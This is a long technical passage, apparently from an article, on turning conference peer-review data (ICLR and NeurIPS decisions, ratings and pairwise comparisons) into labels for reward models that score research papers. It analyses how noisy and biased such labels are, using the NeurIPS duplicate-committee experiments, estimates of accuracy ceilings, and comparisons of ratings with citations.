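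Correcting the probabilities doesn't make the verdicts reliable. Konan and colleagues' best ICLR model correctly classified 69 per cent of accepted papers and 67 per cent of rejected ones. If the conference accepted 300 of 1,000 submissions, such a model would label 207 of the accepted papers and 231 of the rejected ones "Accept". They report that at ICLR's real acceptance rate, 47 per cent of the model's "Accept" verdicts were right, against 82 per cent of its "Reject" verdicts.

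In reinforcement learning, a developer who uses the log-odds as the reward can leave out the acceptance-rate term, because adding the same number to every paper's score doesn't change the order of the scores or the differences between them. If the reward is the probability, the term does change the differences, because the logistic curve is flatter near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

### The mean rating

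Models that predict a mean rating usually train on squared error:

$$L = (f(x) - \bar{r})^2, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction, *r*ₖ is the rating from reviewer *k*, and *K* is the number of reviewers. For Paper A, a prediction of 5 gives a loss of 0.56. This label can distinguish between papers that received the same decision. Paper A now scores well above the paper with four ratings of 1, though both were rejected.

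It might seem that training on each review separately would keep the disagreement that averaging removes. With squared error it doesn't, because

$$\sum_k (f(x)-r_k)^2 = K(f(x)-\bar{r})^2 + \sum_k (r_k-\bar{r})^2$$

and the model cannot affect the last term. That term is 12.75 for Paper A and 0.75 for Paper B, but both papers push the model towards 5.75 with equal force. To keep the disagreement, a developer can have the model predict a probability for each of the six possible ratings and train it with cross-entropy on the individual reviews. The average of the predicted distribution then serves as the score, and its spread shows how divided the reviewers are likely to be.

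Averaging also assumes that equal gaps between ratings represent equal differences in quality, which they don't necessarily. ICLR's 2025 scale had a gap of one point between 5 and 6 and gaps of two points everywhere else. On that scale, a paper with ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 8 would tie with Paper A at 5.75. If the same opinions were recorded on the 2026 scale, where 5 became 4 and 3 became 2, Paper A would average 5.5 and the other paper 5.0.

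A label based on ratings also depends on when the ratings are taken. Kargaran and colleagues ranked ICLR papers by mean rating before and after the authors replied. Nearly 20 per cent of the papers that started in the top 30 per cent had dropped out of it by the end. Some of this movement presumably happened because reviewers came to understand the papers better, but not all of it. The NeurIPS chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then staying silent or critical when they talked to the area chair in private. A label built from the final ratings includes those increases as if they were genuine, whereas the area chair, who heard the private discussion, may have discounted them in the decision.

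### Giving some reviewers more weight

Since reviewers state how confident they are, an obvious refinement is to weight each rating by its reviewer's confidence *c*ₖ:

$$\bar{r}_c = \frac{\sum_k c_k r_k}{\sum_k c_k}$$

For Paper A this gives (12 + 18 + 18 + 16)/12, or 5.33. The score of 3 has the most weight because the reviewer who gave it was the most confident. The loss is again squared error.

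Some evidence supports giving more weight to ratings from more confident reviewers. In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of reviewers who rated the same ICLR 2023 paper. The correlation between their ratings rose from 0.24 when they stated a confidence of 2 to 0.49 when they stated a 5, but only 10 per cent of reviewers stated a 5.

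Agreement may be a poor guide to review quality. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used language models to grade reviews on measures such as whether reviewers supported their claims and whether the claims were correct. These grades had almost no correlation with the reviewers' confidence. The paper also cites an earlier experiment at a leading conference that used human graders and found no correlation. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that the confidence score "may be more a measure of personality". Among borderline ICLR papers, average confidence was nearly identical for acceptances (3.58) and rejections (3.61).

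Confidence weighting may also bias scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that more confident reviewers write longer lists of weaknesses and give lower ratings. If that holds among reviewers of the same paper, weighting lowers scores, most where reviewers disagree. Paper A loses 0.42 points and Paper B only 0.06. For most purposes, the plain mean is probably the safer label.

A better approach, at least in principle, is to estimate each reviewer's reliability from their record. Zahorodnii and colleagues assume that every paper has a true quality and that reviewer *i*'s ratings scatter around it with standard deviation σᵢ. They also assume that no reviewer is consistently harsh or generous. The plain mean of *n* ratings then has an expected squared error of

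$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{n^2}$$

The best weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ², and they reduce the error to

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose we estimate from past reviews that σ is 2 for each of the reviewers who rated Paper A 3 and 8, and 1 for each of the two who rated it 6. Weighting would change Paper A's score to 5.9 and cut its expected squared error from 0.625 to 0.4.

Zahorodnii and colleagues tested the idea on a 2023 neuroscience conference where 589 authors reviewed one another's 527 abstracts, with about nine reviews per abstract. They estimated each reviewer's σ from how far that person's ratings fell from the average on other abstracts. When they predicted an abstract's full average from a subset of its reviews, weighting by reliability lowered the squared error from 0.055 to 0.046. Reviewers whose own abstracts had scored well were not especially good at reviewing,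 and weighting by those scores made no difference.

The method doesn't work for ICLR because it needs far more reviews per paper than ICLR has, and because ICLR doesn't give reviewers an identifier that stays the same from paper to paper, so nobody outside the conference can build up their records. In the researchers' simulations, weighting by past deviations did slightly better than the plain mean at about nine reviews per paper but worse at three, and ICLR papers averaged 3.8 in 2023. The method also defines a good reviewer as one who agrees with everybody else, so it would discount someone who was regularly first to see the value of unusual work.

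Kitch and Shah offer a correction that doesn't need reviewer identities. From 75,859 ICLR 2026 reviews, they learned how reviewers as a group turn scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. They assumed only that a higher sub-score never lowers the rating. They then compared each reviewer's rating with the one the group would have given for the same sub-scores. The median gap was about 0.8 points on the 0–10 scale, and 1 per cent of reviews differed by more than 3 points. In their simplified version of the conference, replacing reviewers' ratings with these group-based ratings would change 16 per cent of decisions.

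A developer could use the implied ratings as labels, which would remove some of the effect of which reviewer a paper happens to get. But Kitch and Shah acknowledge that reviewers can have good reasons to depart from the group, such as a consideration that none of the sub-scores covers. Also, if the authors' reply persuaded a reviewer to raise a 5 to a 6 and the reviewer left the other scores alone, using the implied rating would partly undo the increase. Kargaran and colleagues found that no other score changed in 71 per cent of the ICLR 2025 reviews whose rating changed after the authors' reply.

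### Comparing two papers

Training on pairs uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the constant β set to 1. If the label says that paper *w* is better than paper *l*, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(x_w) - f(x_l)\big)$$

where *f* is the model's score and σ is again the logistic function. By the decisions, Paper B beats Paper A. If the model scores B half a point higher, it gives B a 62 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.47. If it scores B a full point lower, the loss is 1.31.

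The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. The model can learn that B is better than A without learning whether either is any good. To decide whether a paper is worth a researcher's time, a developer would also have to score some papers of known quality for reference.

Accept/reject decisions can only pair an accepted paper with a rejected one, so they can't rank two rejected papers. Mean ratings can rank almost any two papers, but papers with the same mean are tied. A developer can drop the ties or train the model to give each paper an even chance of winning, which pulls their scores together. With either source, the number of pairs overstates the amount of data. A set of 300 accepted and 700 rejected papers gives 210,000 pairs but contains only 1,000 decisions.

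In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built pairwise labels from more than 11,000 papers at ICLR 2024, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. They had a language model reduce each paper to its goal, main advance, methods and experimental plan, so that a judge would compare ideas rather than writing. They then paired papers on similar topics and labelled each pair three times, by overall rating, contribution and soundness. Matching by topic is sensible because Xu and colleagues found that decision rates for the same score vary by area at ICLR.

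Before comparing papers from different conferences, Wang and colleagues shifted the scores so that every conference had the same average. This assumes that each conference's papers are equally good on average. NeurIPS publishes few reviews of rejected papers, so its papers in the data are probably mostly accepted ones, and part of their higher average would then be deserved. The shift lowers each NeurIPS paper's contribution score by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which is enough to reverse a close comparison, so it is safer to pair papers only within one conference and year.

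Most of the label noise is probably in close comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 269 pairs, and the ones it got wrong differed by an average of only 0.11 points in rating, 0.14 in soundness and 0.20 in contribution. The Bradley–Terry loss treats a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 3. Leaving out the closest pairs, or giving them less weight, would reduce how much the model learns from differences that may be accidental.

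### What kind of quality the labels record

The overall rating combines several qualities, and the archives contain some evidence of how reviewers weigh them. Kang and colleagues calculated how strongly each aspect score correlated with the overall recommendation in the donated ACL 2017 reviews.

| Aspect | Correlation with overall recommendation |
|---|---|
| Substance | 0.59 |
| Clarity of the writing | 0.42 |
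| Fit with the conference | 0.30 |
| Likely impact | 0.16 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 0.15 |
| Originality | 0.08 |
| Soundness or correctness | 0.01 |

Substance here means the amount of work, whatever its quality. Taken at face value, the table implies that a reward model trained on these recommendations would learn to favour long, clear papers whether or not they were correct.

With only 275 reviews of 137 papers, chance alone could easily move each correlation by 0.1, so the order of the bottom two means nothing. Chance can't plausibly explain why soundness came out so far below substance, but the selection of papers might partly explain it. ACL had accepted 88 of the 137 papers, so the false trade-off that appears among accepted papers could be hiding some of soundness's influence.

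Newer and much larger samples from ICLR show a different pattern. Kargaran and colleagues found that the overall rating in 2024 and 2025 correlated most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness. Kitch and Shah found the same order in 2026, and attributed 47 per cent of the sub-scores' power to predict the rating to contribution and the least to presentation. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 human reviews of 140 papers written by its automated research system. In those reviews, the overall rating had a correlation of 0.74 with contribution, 0.65 with soundness and 0.45 with presentation.

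So the near-zero figure for soundness probably reflects the ACL sample more than reviewers in general. But the newer correlations may be too high, because the same person fills in the whole form at one sitting, and a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may mark it down on everything.

None of these scores measures whether the research later proves useful. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) compared the mean ratings of ICLR 2020 papers with their citation counts. The rank correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, but −0.04 among papers accepted as spotlights and −0.01 among those accepted for talks. Most of the overall correlation came from the divide between accepted and rejected papers, and acceptance itself brings a paper more readers. There is little sign that a half-point difference in mean rating between two good papers predicts their influence, though with only 107 spotlights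 and 48 talks, the comparison could have missed a modest correlation.

### Soundness alone, or the overall rating?

A developer can train on a single sub-score by replacing the mean rating with, say, the mean soundness score and keeping the same squared-error loss. Soundness has advantages as a target. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS asks under the heading of quality whether a submission is technically sound and whether theory or experiments support its claims. Those questions make sense in any science, while the value of a contribution depends on what a particular community cares about at the time. NeurIPS tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment. An AI system that produces unsound papers in bulk would also do more harm than one that produces dull ones.

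There is only weak evidence that soundness labels are less noisy too, even though correctness seems less a matter of taste. The journal *PLOS ONE* instructs reviewers to judge accuracy and ignore importance, yet *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) found that its reviewers still agreed poorly, even after several rounds of revision. GPT-5, however, matched the soundness labels in 83 per cent of Wang and colleagues' pairs and the contribution labels in only 70 per cent. This might mean that soundness is easier to judge from a summary, although GPT-5 could have seen some of the reviews in training.

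Training on soundness alone rewards triviality, and this is the decisive objection to it. The easiest way to write a sound paper is to claim almost nothing, and a heavily optimised system would learn to do that. The overall rating penalises pointless work, but it can also mislead a developer, because an exciting claim can raise the rating of a paper with a weak experiment.

It is better to predict soundness and contribution separately and combine them with an explicit rule. The rule shouldn't be a simple weighted sum, which fitted the ICLR reviews worst of all the versions Kitch and Shah tried. Reviewers give little credit for an important idea with weak evidence, or for careful evidence on a minor question. Raising one sub-score by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the paper's other sub-scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

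That pattern is a reasonable standard for finished papers but an awkward reward for a system that is still learning. The papers in *FARS* averaged 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, lower on both than papers withdrawn from ICLR in 2024 and 2025. At that level, fixing the experiments would barely raise the overall rating. If the model predicts each score separately, a developer can reward improvements in soundness directly, then add the overall rating once the papers are good enough for better experiments to raise it.

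## How much of a label would survive a second set of reviewers

Every label described so far depends partly on which reviewers a paper got. The most direct way to measure that dependence is to give the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and compare their decisions. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 10 per cent of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers randomly into two committees. They split the area chairs by hand so that each committee had enough expertise. The two committees then reviewed each chosen paper independently.

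Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 conference, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly divided these people between two copies of the paper. The reviewers didn't know a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
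| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | – | 118 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The chance figures are for two committees that accept papers at random. If each accepts a fraction *a*, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the papers. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 per cent on average, so random committees would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent of the papers. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

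An accept label from 2021 had a 49 per cent chance of surviving a second committee, and a reject label had an 85 per cent chance. Reject labels survived more often mostly because rejections are more common. A lottery would have confirmed 77 per cent of them.

NeurIPS also selects a few accepted papers for talks, called orals, and for shorter spotlight presentations. Selection for either is clearly weak evidence that a paper is better than other accepted ones, so these papers would be unreliable examples of outstanding work for a developer to use. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. A paper on one list had an 89 per cent chance of missing the other, compared with 97 per cent if the choices had been random. These numbers are small, and the chairs also considered how widely interesting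 a paper was.

Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the papers the committees had split on. In 48 per cent of the answers, they described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. The respondents conceded in only 7 per cent of the answers that the other committee had been right.

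Two features of the 2021 experiment distort the headline figure in opposite directions. Some authors replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviews, which probably increased disagreement. The 118 withdrawn papers count as agreements, although no committee decided on them. The committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the 764 papers that received two decisions.

### How much of a rating comes from the paper

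The experiments compared decisions, but a developer who trains on ratings needs to know how noisy those are. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of paper *i*'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh reviewer *j* generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts, estimated from about 6,000 scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in general harshness accounted for only 9 per cent of the total variance, and the rest was split almost equally between the shared part and reviewers' particular opinions.

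With those numbers, the scores of two individual reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence considered this consistent with the 0.55 they had measured between committees. But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of at least three reviewers' scores, and averaging should have raised it to about 0.75. A likely reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, so some of their agreement would have come from the discussion rather than the paper.

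The same problem affects estimates for ICLR, where nobody has run a duplicate-committee experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to work out from public ratings what such an experiment would find. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Huang used an ordered-probit model, which treats each rating as a rounded version of a continuous opinion:

$$\text{opinion}_{ij} = \theta_i + e_{ij}, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \quad e_{ij} \sim N(0, 1)$$

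The paper contributes $\theta_i$ and the reviewer contributes the noise $e_{ij}$. Cut-points, which the model estimates separately for each year, turn the opinion into one of the ratings on that year's form. The noise has a variance of 1 by definition, so the paper's share of the variation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

This share ranged from 38 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent in 2017, and was 43 per cent in 2025. Huang then fitted a second model that predicts decisions from the mean and spread of the ratings, and used both models to simulate two new committees for every paper 1,000 times. With each year's usual number of reviewers, the committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. In 2025, increasing the number of reviewers from two to four would have cut disagreement from 30 to 24 per cent.

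To check the method, Huang compared the simulation for 2021 with the NeurIPS experiment from that year, after matching the acceptance rates. With four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9 per cent of papers, while the real ones disagreed on 26.6 per cent of those that received decisions. With three reviewers, the simulated figure was 24.0 per cent, close enough to the real one for chance to explain the difference. Public reviews suggest that four was the usual number at NeurIPS, so the method probably overstates how consistent reviewing is.

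Discussion among reviewers is one possible cause of the gap, because ICLR's archive has only the final ratings. Suppose four reviewers start with ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 8, talk, and settle on 5, 6, 6 and 6. The model treats their agreement as an effect of the paper, though another group might have settled on lower numbers. Huang also suggests randomness in the area chairs' decisions as a possible cause. The main simulation accepts every paper whose estimated chance of acceptance is at least 50 per cent. When Huang instead drew each decision at random according to that chance, disagreement with four reviewers per paper rose to 25.7 per cent, which nearly closes the gap.

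Using mean ratings as the training label avoids the extra noise if area chairs cause it, but not if discussion does, because the ratings then contain it too.

The comparison with NeurIPS is much better at ruling out low reviewer noise than high reviewer noise. When Huang assumed low noise by setting the paper's share to 70 per cent, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5 per cent, far below the real figure. Assuming high noise, with a share of 20 per cent, gave 25.6 per cent, which fits well. The range of 38 to 58 per cent is therefore best read as an upper estimate. The analysis is also exploratory, because Huang wrote the plan for it after starting to fit the models.

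Noise in the ratings limits how well any model can predict them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) estimated a reliability of 0.327 for a single ICLR 2025 reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. Reliability here means the expected correlation with an equally large, independent set of reviews. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average rating of all possible reviewers could reach a correlation of only √0.663, or 0.81, with the recorded mean. The reliability estimate may be too high because it also comes from reviewers who had talked to one another. Using the NeurIPS correlation of 0.586 instead would lower the limit to 0.77.

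### The accuracy ceiling

For decision labels, the corresponding limit is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach given the noise in the decisions. Konan and colleagues estimated it from the 2021 experiment.

Suppose that paper *i* has a probability $p_i$ of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee. Two committees that decide independently will then disagree about it with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Konan and colleagues took the acceptance rate as 26 per cent and the disagreement rate as 23 per cent:

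$$E[p] = 0.26, \qquad E[2p(1-p)] = 0.23$$

Rearranging gives the average of $p^2$, and from that the variance:

$$E[p^2] = 0.26 - \frac{0.23}{2} = 0.145, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p) = 0.145 - 0.26^2 \approx 0.077$$

If every paper had the same chance of acceptance, *p*, the variance of *p* would be zero. If committees always agreed, every *p* would be 0 or 1 and the variance would be 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.192. The estimated variance is about 40 per cent of that value.

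A mean and a variance don't determine the distribution of acceptance probabilities, so Konan and colleagues assumed a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1. Matching the mean and variance gives α ≈ 0.39 and β ≈ 1.10. With these values, most papers have little chance of acceptance, and a long tail of better papers have chances that extend towards certainty.

The best possible predictor has access to each paper's *p* but not to how its particular committee will vote. It predicts acceptance when *p* is above 0.5 and is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Its average accuracy over the distribution is 83.3 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for rejecting every paper.

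On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the best cut-off is lower. A paper with *p* above the average of 0.26 is now more likely to belong to the accepted half, so the predictor should accept it. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(p > 0.26 \mid \text{accepted}) + P(p \le 0.26 \mid \text{rejected})\right] \approx 80.2\%$$

Under the fitted distribution, the chance that a second committee would accept an already accepted paper is $E[p^2]/E[p]$, or 0.145/0.26, which is 56 per cent. The figure in the experiment was 49 per cent. The two differ because the fit uses the 26 per cent acceptance rate for the whole conference, while the disagreement rate comes from the duplicated papers, of which each committee accepted only 22.7 per cent.

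Using 22.7 per cent corrects the prediction but barely changes the ceiling. Removing the withdrawn papers has a larger effect, lowering the ceiling on balanced data to about 76 per cent. It is also the fairer comparison, because Konan and colleagues excluded withdrawn papers from their data.

The shape of the distribution matters too. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) proposed a simpler model of the 2014 experiment, in which every committee rejects papers that fail basic standards and accepts the others at random, all with the same probability. François fitted the model to an early figure, that 60 per cent of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other, which is higher than the final data show. Applied to the 764 papers with two decisions in 2021, the model implies that 53 per cent met the standards and that each of those had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance.

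| Model and data | Accepted papers accepted again | Ceiling at the natural rate | Ceiling on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, as Konan and colleagues fitted it | 56% | 83% | 80% |
| Beta, with the duplicated papers' acceptance rate | 49% | 83% | 79% |
| Beta, without withdrawn papers | 49% | 81% | 76% |
| Weighted coin, without withdrawn papers | 49% | 74% | 82% |

The last two rows fit the same acceptance and disagreement rates, yet their ceilings differ by 6 or 7 percentage points. In the weighted-coin model, no paper has more than an even chance of acceptance, so at the natural rate even a perfect judge of papers can do no better than reject everything. The experiment therefore supports only a rough ceiling of 75 to 80 per cent on balanced data. The 68 per cent that Konan and colleagues' model reached on ICLR papers may be closer to the limit than their figure of 80 per cent suggests.

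Konan and colleagues' model could in principle exceed the ceiling, because the calculation assumes that the predictor has no information about the actual committee. They use the version of each paper that authors uploaded after reading their reviews, and changes made for those reviewers may reveal what they objected to.

### How often a comparison picks the wrong paper

Pairwise labels turn the same noise into wrong answers about which paper is better. Suppose that each reviewer's rating is the paper's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If one paper is truly better by δ and both have *n* reviewers, the difference between their mean ratings has an average of δ and a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). The better paper gets the higher mean with probability

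$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, δ = 0.5 and four reviewers, this is Φ(0.71), or 76 per cent. Almost a quarter of such labels would be wrong.

| True gap | 1 reviewer | 4 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 16 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

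Doubling the gap between two papers' scores helps as much as quadrupling the number of reviewers. A developer can't add reviewers to an old conference, so the practical remedy is to leave out the pairs with the closest scores. But the model is then trained on fewer of the close comparisons it may later have to make.

The NeurIPS data also give an estimate for ordinary pairs. If scores follow a bell curve and the committees' means have a correlation *R*, two committees will put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability

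$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin R}{\pi}$$

For *R* = 0.586 this is about 70 per cent. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time. The co-authors knew the work far better than any reviewer, so much of the noise may be real difference of opinion rather than carelessness.

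A reward model can still learn from labels this unreliable. Suppose that adding a careful control experiment makes a paper 0.5 points better, and that the training data contain 1,000 pairs that differ only in this respect. With four reviewers per paper, about 240 labels will be wrong and about 760, give or take 14, will favour the paper with the control. The model will almost certainly learn this pattern, and it may rank papers better than the individual labels did.

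Suppose that reviewers add 0.75 points to any paper on a fashionable topic. An unfashionable paper that is truly 0.5 points better will then be rated 0.25 points lower on average. It wins only 36 per cent of comparisons with four reviewers and 24 per cent with 16, because averaging more ratings reduces the noise but leaves the bias. A model trained on a thousand such pairs would learn to prefer the worse paper.

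Averaging also works only for features that many papers share. If reviewers missed an unusual mistake in one proof, training on the other papers in the archive won't correct the error in that label. Label noise in a test set lowers a good model's measured accuracy however many papers the set contains, so the model will look worse than it is. A developer who can pay for extra reviews would probably gain more from using them on a few hundred test papers than from spreading them thinly over the training data.

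### Agreement and correctness

None of these calculations shows that the opinion reviewers share is right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if errors are inevitable, inconsistent ones may even be preferable, because consistent errors would reject the same kind of paper every time.

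In a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models were more consistent than human committees, especially when the models came from the same family. Models with similar training could easily share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of good judgement, which matters to anyone thinking of replacing noisy human labels with a language model's.

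To test correctness, researchers need an outside measure of a paper's quality, and most use citations. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. The correlation between a paper's review score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680. Of these, 427 had appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI, 57 at AISTATS and 33 at ICML, all established conferences in the field. Among the rejected papers they found, scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations. The most cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

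Later evidence supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations of 0.085 to 0.103 for accepted NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, using over 2,000 papers from each year. The relationship is real but too weak to help much in choosing between two accepted papers.

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, compared how well review scores and authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations. Before the ICML 2023 reviews came out, they asked researchers with several submissions to rank them. They then counted citations over 16 months. Among accepted papers, those their authors had ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations, and those ranked lowest averaged 13.8. When each author's accepted papers were sorted by final review score instead,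 the gap was smaller, 25.6 against 17.6, and could have been due to chance. Among rejected papers, the gap by review score was smaller still, 10.0 against 9.2.

The evidence from ICLR 2025 is more favourable. Konan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between ratings and citations in a small sample. Huang and Zhou had language models score papers from the same year in five ways, and the human ratings tracked citations better than any of the five sets of model scores.

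Reviewers' ratings seem to match other measures of influence less well. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined disruptiveness, meaning how far a paper redirects later work instead of extending earlier work. Across ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, mean ratings had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness. The most disruptive tenth included 10.3 per cent of rejected papers and 9.5 per cent of accepted ones.

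The ratings may still be meaningful, because citations are themselves a poor measure of quality. They favour popular subjects and miss a paper's use in industry or public policy. A careful negative result may save many people time and still attract few citations. A paper's fame can also bias the ratings of the models being tested. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found that language models' ratings matched later citations better than they matched human ratings. The models' ratings may reflect merits that reviewers overlooked, but they may also reflect what the models learned in training about which papers became well known.

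NeurIPS did not intend its 2014 quality score to predict influence. It asked reviewers separately whether a paper might have a major impact, and warned them that technically strong papers sometimes lead to little further research. Among accepted papers, the impact answers predicted citations slightly better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. But the two committees agreed less on impact than on quality, and their impact answers had a correlation of only 0.27. A developer who wants to reward influence would start with an even less reliable label, whether it came from reviewers' forecasts or from citation counts.

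## Why the same score means different things across fields, venues and years

Extra reviewers reduce the noise in a paper's rating, but they don't correct for any differences in how fields and years use the scale. A developer who pools ratings across fields and years assumes that a 5 means about the same quality in each. If that is wrong, the reward model learns these scoring differences along with the differences between good and bad papers.

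### The same rating in different fields

Xu and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026 on 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. They sorted the papers into 219 topics with software that groups texts by meaning. For most comparisons, they let a paper count towards several topics and kept only the 146 topics with at least 250 papers.

ICLR accepted 30.4 per cent of the papers overall. The rate varied by topic, from 18.3 per cent for recognition to 46.0 per cent for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs. Chance explains some of this range, but 19 topics still differed from the overall rate after the strictest correction for testing so many.

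Some topics may attract better papers, so Xu and colleagues also compared papers with the same mean rating. For each of five ratings, they took every paper within 0.125 points of that rating, kept the topics with at least 50 such papers, and averaged the five highest and the five lowest topic acceptance rates.

| Mean rating | Topics | All papers accepted | Top five topics | Bottom five topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
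| 4.0 | 76 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 62 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 55 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 40 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 36 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

The gap of 46 percentage points at a rating of 5.0 greatly overstates the usual effect of topic, partly because it compares the extremes of 55 topics. The table also pools raw ratings from six years, during which the rating a paper needed for acceptance fell. Suppose that a 5.0 gave every paper, whatever its topic, a 10 per cent chance of acceptance before 2026 and a 60 per cent chance in 2026. A new topic with 80 per cent of its 5.0 papers in 2026 would have an acceptance rate of 50 per cent at that rating, and an old topic with 10 per cent of them in 2026 would have a rate of 15 per cent, even though topic had no effect on a paper's chances in either period.

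Within 2026, the median gap between two topics' acceptance rates at a rating of 5.0 was 6.18 percentage points. That gap could be mostly chance, because if two topics had 75 papers each and the same true acceptance rate of 50 per cent, the median gap would still be about 5.5 points.

A regression gives better evidence that topic matters. Xu and colleagues predicted each decision from the paper's rating, with a separate curve for each year, and then added all 146 topics to the model. If topic made no difference, the test statistic would average 146, and a value at least as high as the 180.4 they found would occur about 3 times in 100. Adding the reviewers' confidence, their disagreement and the length of their reviews did not weaken the result. So topic helps somewhat to predict decisions even when the ratings are known, but probably much less than the table suggests.

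Xu and colleagues stress that none of this shows which papers were better. Papers with equal ratings may differ in quality, and an area chair who accepts lower-rated papers in one field may be correcting for harsh reviewers there or using information that the ratings omit. ICLR asks its senior area chairs to calibrate decisions across the area chairs they oversee. The audit found no support for two simple explanations: topics with more confident reviewers did not have higher bars, and areas that grew faster did not have larger falls in acceptance. It covers only ICLR because NeurIPS publishes too few rejected papers for the same test.

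This makes it hard for a developer to choose between ratings and decisions as the training label. Decisions are fairer across fields if area chairs correct for harsh reviewers, but ratings are fairer if area chairs favour certain fields. Developers can't tell from the public data which is happening.

### The scale keeps changing

ICLR has changed its rating scale repeatedly. Huang confirmed the scales up to 2025 from the ratings, and *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) describes the newest one.

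| ICLR round | Ratings a reviewer could give |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 and 2021 | Every whole number from 1 to 10 |
| 2020 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 2022–2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2027 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

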